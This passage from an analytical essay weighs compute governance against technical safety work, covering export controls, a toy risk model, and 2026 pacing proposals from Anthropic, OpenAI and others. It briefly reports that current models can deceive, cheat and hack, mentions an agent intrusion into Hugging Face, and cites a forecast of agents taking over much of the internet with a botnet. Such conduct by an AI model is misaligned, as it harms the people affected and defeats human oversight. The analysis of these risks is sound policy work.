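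Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and some of its claims are exaggerated. ChinaTalk cites Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which is hard to reconcile with the production figures. If Huawei can't make enough chips, it won't necessarily pick up the sales Nvidia loses, and Chinese developers will have less compute. The argument about dependence is stronger. A supplier can attach conditions to its chips only while the customer needs them, so anyone who hopes to use compute for safety later has a reason not to drive customers away now. But dependence is useful only if the supplier is willing to refuse a sale at some point, and Nvidia makes its case without saying when it would.

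Data centre operators complain instead that the rule punishes investment that followed the law as everyone understood it. Many built sites in South-East Asia while BIS's old advice on renting still stood. They also object that the rule serves a rivalry to which Malaysia isn't a party. China's government has long said that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back a competitor.

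### Power, privacy and lost benefits

Some objections would apply even if safety were the only aim. People who decide who gets chips gain power over any business or research that depends on AI, and could use it to harm political opponents or favour friends. Measures that make control easier can increase this risk. For example, moving the world's chips into a few large data centres would help inspectors, but it would also leave fewer people in charge of the chips.

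Inspecting what chips are doing puts privacy at risk because inspectors may also learn about a company's methods or customers. *The Closing Window* predicts that if nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, countries might have to let each other see all the work on their chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. It also argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on AI research, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. One attraction of governing compute was that chips, unlike people, have no civil liberties, but a strict enough regime seems to involve governing people too.

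Controls also restrict beneficial uses of compute, because harmless and dangerous projects use the same chips. Above the November rule's limit, a data centre needs a licence to supply a Chinese medical research company, but not to supply a shopping site that uses the chips only to recommend products.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these dangers in their 2024 paper and propose five guardrails. They say policymakers should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve compute controls for dangers serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. They also want policymakers to regularly review which chips are controlled and to give the people affected safeguards, such as clear limits on officials' powers.

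The US controls meet these standards only in part. The limit on rented chips does not affect small customers, but the servers in the Earthmade case allegedly included RTX 4090s and 5090s, which Nvidia sells for video games. BIS has revised its rules often, yet it left the AI Diffusion Rule on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half. The November rule took effect before the public could comment on it, and it leaves "significant" computing power undefined. Better drafting could fix most of these problems, but the guardrail for small-scale computing will be harder to keep. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can pose the same danger, so a regime meant to prevent that danger would have to cover them too. Its supporters would eventually have to give up either the guardrail or that aim.

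## Whether the two routes replace or support each other

Anyone with limited money or political influence has to divide it between technical safety and restraining developers. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe discussed a closely related choice, between work on AI safety and work on managing competition, and wrote that the two are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes when progress on one means less is needed from the other. Developers who aren't racing have time for a slow and expensive safety method, and a cheap method makes a race less dangerous. They are complements when progress on one makes the other more useful. Dafoe suggests that a better understanding of competition could help researchers choose which safety problems to work on, and that technical advances in verification could make international coordination easier.

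Compute doesn't appear in this passage, but controlling it is one way to manage competition, because a developer without chips can't race.

### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers shows that the two routes can be substitutes and complements at the same time. Suppose that n developers are able to build dangerous AI, and that a safety method exists which works with probability s. Each developer has an independent chance q of not using it, and one developer without it is enough to cause a catastrophe. The outcome is good only if the method works and everyone uses it:

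chance of a good outcome = s × (1 − q)ⁿ

Technical work raises s, and control over compute lowers n. With q at 0.1, the results are:

| | 10 developers | 3 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Method has a 50% chance of working | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Method is certain to work | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Starting from 0.17, cutting the number of developers to three helps about as much as perfecting the method. But perfecting the method adds 0.17 when there are ten developers and 0.36 when there are three. Restraint and technical work are complements in the sense that each roughly doubles the value of the other.

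The two routes can also substitute for each other when the target is fixed and modest. For a one-in-three chance of a good outcome, the method has to work with probability 0.96 if there are ten developers, 0.56 if there are five, and 0.46 if there are three. Higher targets require both routes. With ten developers, even a perfect method can't raise the chance above 0.35, and if the method works only half the time, cutting the number of developers to one can't raise it above 0.45.

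Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. If nobody is able to build dangerous AI, n is zero and the formula gives s, although nobody could then cause a catastrophe by building it. The model therefore leaves out the one case in which restraint alone is enough.

It also treats q as fixed, but both routes probably change it. More developers would use a cheaper method. Having fewer competitors might reduce the pressure to skip it, or might leave two evenly matched companies racing harder than before. The developers' choices are also not really independent, since companies copy each other's practices and hire each other's staff.

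It also matters which developers are excluded. If nine developers are certain to use the method and the tenth is certain not to, an authority that excludes seven of the nine achieves nothing. The formula assumes that the people controlling compute exclude developers regardless of how cautious they are, which may be a fair description of rules that sort customers by nationality.

Finally, the model has no time in it, and most arguments for restraint are about time.

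### Restraint first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. It spent much of its history on mathematical research into how to make a highly capable system pursue the goals its makers intended. In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI said it no longer expected such research to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

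The toy model helps explain why MIRI wants a halt and not just a smaller industry. MIRI's leaders think s is close to zero. If s is 0.02, cutting the number of developers from ten to three raises the chance of a good outcome only from 0.7% to 1.5%. That gain hardly justifies a diplomatic campaign, and only stopping every developer would make much difference.

No other position depends as heavily on compute. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares suggested that the limit on unmonitored hardware might have to be as low as eight of the best GPUs of 2024. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for a year do about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold. A limit this low makes sense if nobody knows where the danger starts and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling, but it would bring many university departments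 under international inspection.

MIRI's conclusion follows if its pessimism is right. But if s is 0.5, a permanent halt gives up benefits that a mixture of the two routes could have delivered reasonably safely. Even a temporary halt would need somebody to do the technical work that MIRI has moved away from.

### Buying time for technical work

In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives restraint a more limited role, as one of three abilities that a civilisation needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to make new levels of capability safe. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. The toy model leaves out risk evaluation, but without it nobody knows when to start or stop using restraint. Both routes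 contribute to risk evaluation, since engineers test models and compute records show who is about to train a large one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted a version of this argument in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that having "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

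Amodei changed his mind about speed because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the intrusion into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, which is relevant to how much weight to give this forecast, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

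A rough calculation shows how much the extra time might help. Suppose each year of work removes a quarter of the remaining chance that the safety method fails. After two years, s rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and with three developers the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.36 to 0.52. But algorithms keep improving during those years, so more developers may become able to build dangerous AI. If their number grows from three to five, the chance is 0.42, still higher than before the delay. If it grows to seven, the chance is 0.34, and the delay has done harm. Delay therefore helps only if technical work progresses faster than the ability to build dangerous systems spreads. Control over compute can slow that spread, which makes it useful to people who don't want a permanent halt.

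Many people inside the industry want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement urging the US government to support international work on engineering and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, did not call for an immediate slowdown. They also disagreed about pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

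### Technical work first, and opposition to slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic's founding strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies mainly on technical work and setting an example. A company at the frontier develops safety methods, publishes them, and attracts employees and customers who care about them, so competitors follow.

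In the toy model, a successful example lowers q. If each of ten developers became half as likely to skip the method, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 0.17 to 0.30, even if no one were refused chips. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that competitors are then drawn into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, and that the safety Anthropic is racing towards is inadequate. He also says Amodei doesn't explain in his essay why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if it couldn't. Lowering q achieves little if s is low, so the strategy depends on this missing argument.

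Others oppose any slowdown or doubt that one will happen. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a product does little to address a danger that arises inside a laboratory, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

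Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, criticizes the regulator instead. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the second complaint, but only until one of them catches up with the largest. The first complaint applies even more strongly to compute governance, because officials who control chips control every use of them.

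### Do the proposals of 2026 rely on compute?

The employees' statement doesn't mention compute, and neither of the two largest AI developers now wants to make it the main limit on domestic development. Amodei's position changed during the year. In June he proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). In November he preferred capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He didn't propose values for these thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, with an exception for safety work.

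OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on its main test set, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its latest models below 0.8. If these figures are natural logarithms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model at 0.8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2. These small changes accompanied large gains in ability. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand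 and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects AI to help with that work too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with advances in pre-training.

When algorithms improve, a developer under a cap on training compute can build a better model with the same number of operations. A limit on perplexity has the clear advantage that a developer who reaches it has to stop, however efficient the algorithms are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who called perplexity much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

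But perplexity doesn't reflect anything done after pre-training. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress from reasoning systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's own loss curve and welcomed a shared measure, but he too stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Companies also use different test sets and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers their scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

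Compute is central to two proposals from outside the companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four tentative options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The second would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The third would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. The fourth would limit risk, as judged by independent assessors. Their example limit of less than 1% existential risk a month would still allow about 11% a year. They admit that such judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

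*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November by two of the same group, proposes a way to check how a company divides its compute (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it took, and which model and data it used. The company would then classify the jobs, publish the totals every two weeks or so, and let an outside auditor verify them. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that with further safeguards auditors could limit the error to about 6%. They worry most that a company would run research on unlogged chips or label capabilities research as something else.

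These plans let companies keep all their chips but limit some of what they can do with them, whereas export controls restrict access to chips. The plans still count as compute governance under the working definition because they allocate compute to influence how people develop AI.

Amodei still relies on compute in foreign policy. He wants to keep chip export controls and limit China's remote access to data centres, and he backs the Chip Security Act and two related bills. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered his November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI adds that their plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. So in Amodei's plans compute has become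 a tool for slowing foreign rivals, while both he and OpenAI would measure progress at home by other means.

Compute still matters alongside those other means. Developers can use scaling laws to roughly predict a training run's final loss from its planned compute, so an agency that wanted to stop a run before it crossed a limit would probably need to know how many chips the developer had set aside for it.

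### Unused chips and sudden jumps

A temporary limit on training can create a risk of a sudden jump in scale when it ends. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If a government capped their size for two years while companies kept buying chips at the old rate, the first run after the cap could use 25 times as much compute as the last one before it. Without the cap, developers would have reached the same size in smaller steps and could have tested the models along the way. A complete ban on training would also leave better algorithms unused until it ended. If researchers improved algorithms threefold a year during a two-year ban, the combined jump would be equivalent to 225 times as much compute.

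The size of the jump depends on how the limit works. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and a government that restricted the supply of chips, instead of their use, would leave no stock of unused chips to release. Reallocating chips to other work keeps them in use but doesn't prevent a jump. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that raised the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 20% back to 66% would more than triple that research overnight. The obvious remedy is to lift the limit in steps, with tests at each one. This requires the people in charge to keep control until the limit is fully lifted, which is hardest if it ends because an agreement has collapsed.

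### Restrictions on safety research

Safety researchers need chips and capable models too. If Amodei is right that researchers have learned things from current models that they couldn't have learned from those of 2023, a halt in 2023 would have prevented them from learning those things. A halt now would also keep researchers from studying failures that appear only in stronger models. But the automated researchers described earlier trained small models on very little compute, so a cap on the largest training runs wouldn't have affected that stage of their work.

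Most of the 2026 proposals deal with this by exempting safety research, so someone has to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it a better product. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This closes a large loophole but puts some useful safety work under the limit. Lifland and colleagues would avoid the classification by requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the compute reserved for safety. A company would be reluctant to use this compute for commercially valuable work, since it would have to publish the results. But it might also be reluctant to do safety research that reveals how its best models work, and some of the published results could help attackers.

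### Helping rivals

When one developer slows down, others may catch up. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, as Freedom Bunker points out, while Anthropic was postponing a training run. If the most careful developer is the one that slows down, the leading systems may become less safe.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety, it would be up to 18 months short. The rest has to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow China down, and Amodei wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, and protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic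 has also argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it.

Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than the simple comparison implies. thezvi also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. Both claims are hard to test before a slowdown happens.

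The two measures also work against each other. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted by Alberto. Beijing has an interest in saying so, but the plan does ask more of China than of the United States, because it invites China to slow down while denying it chips. China would be more likely to accept a joint slowdown if the United States could offer to relax the chip controls.

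### Voluntary pauses

Several of the slowdowns of 2026 were voluntary, including OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face intrusion. A voluntary pause has advantages over a compute rule. The company knows what it is building, can act within hours, and needs no new law. But it can change its mind, and its competitors don't have to pause too.

Anthropic once made a more formal promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stronger safeguards to more capable models. The policy used to include commitments to slow down or stop on its own if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Version 3 dropped those commitments, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this, because a company gives up little by promising to stop alone while stopping seems unlikely,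 but much more once the danger is near and competitors are close behind.

Yet Anthropic later slowed down without the promise. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, and more than 100 were to follow. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei calls these steps experiments and doesn't present them as permanent commitments. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

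Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay it was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog does concede one piece of evidence of a real delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

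Compute rules can bind companies that would never volunteer, but governments change their minds too. The United States, for example, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule without enforcing it. American chip controls also give nobody the authority to halt a training run in California, so they don't reach the companies that paused.

Compute records could still make a voluntary pause more credible. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, though thezvi says they have so far given evaluators less. An evaluator who could read a log like Dean and Larsen's would see whether pre-training had begun, because a run of that size uses too many chips for too long to be mistaken for anything else. The evaluator would still have to test the next model to judge whether the six weeks had made it any safer.
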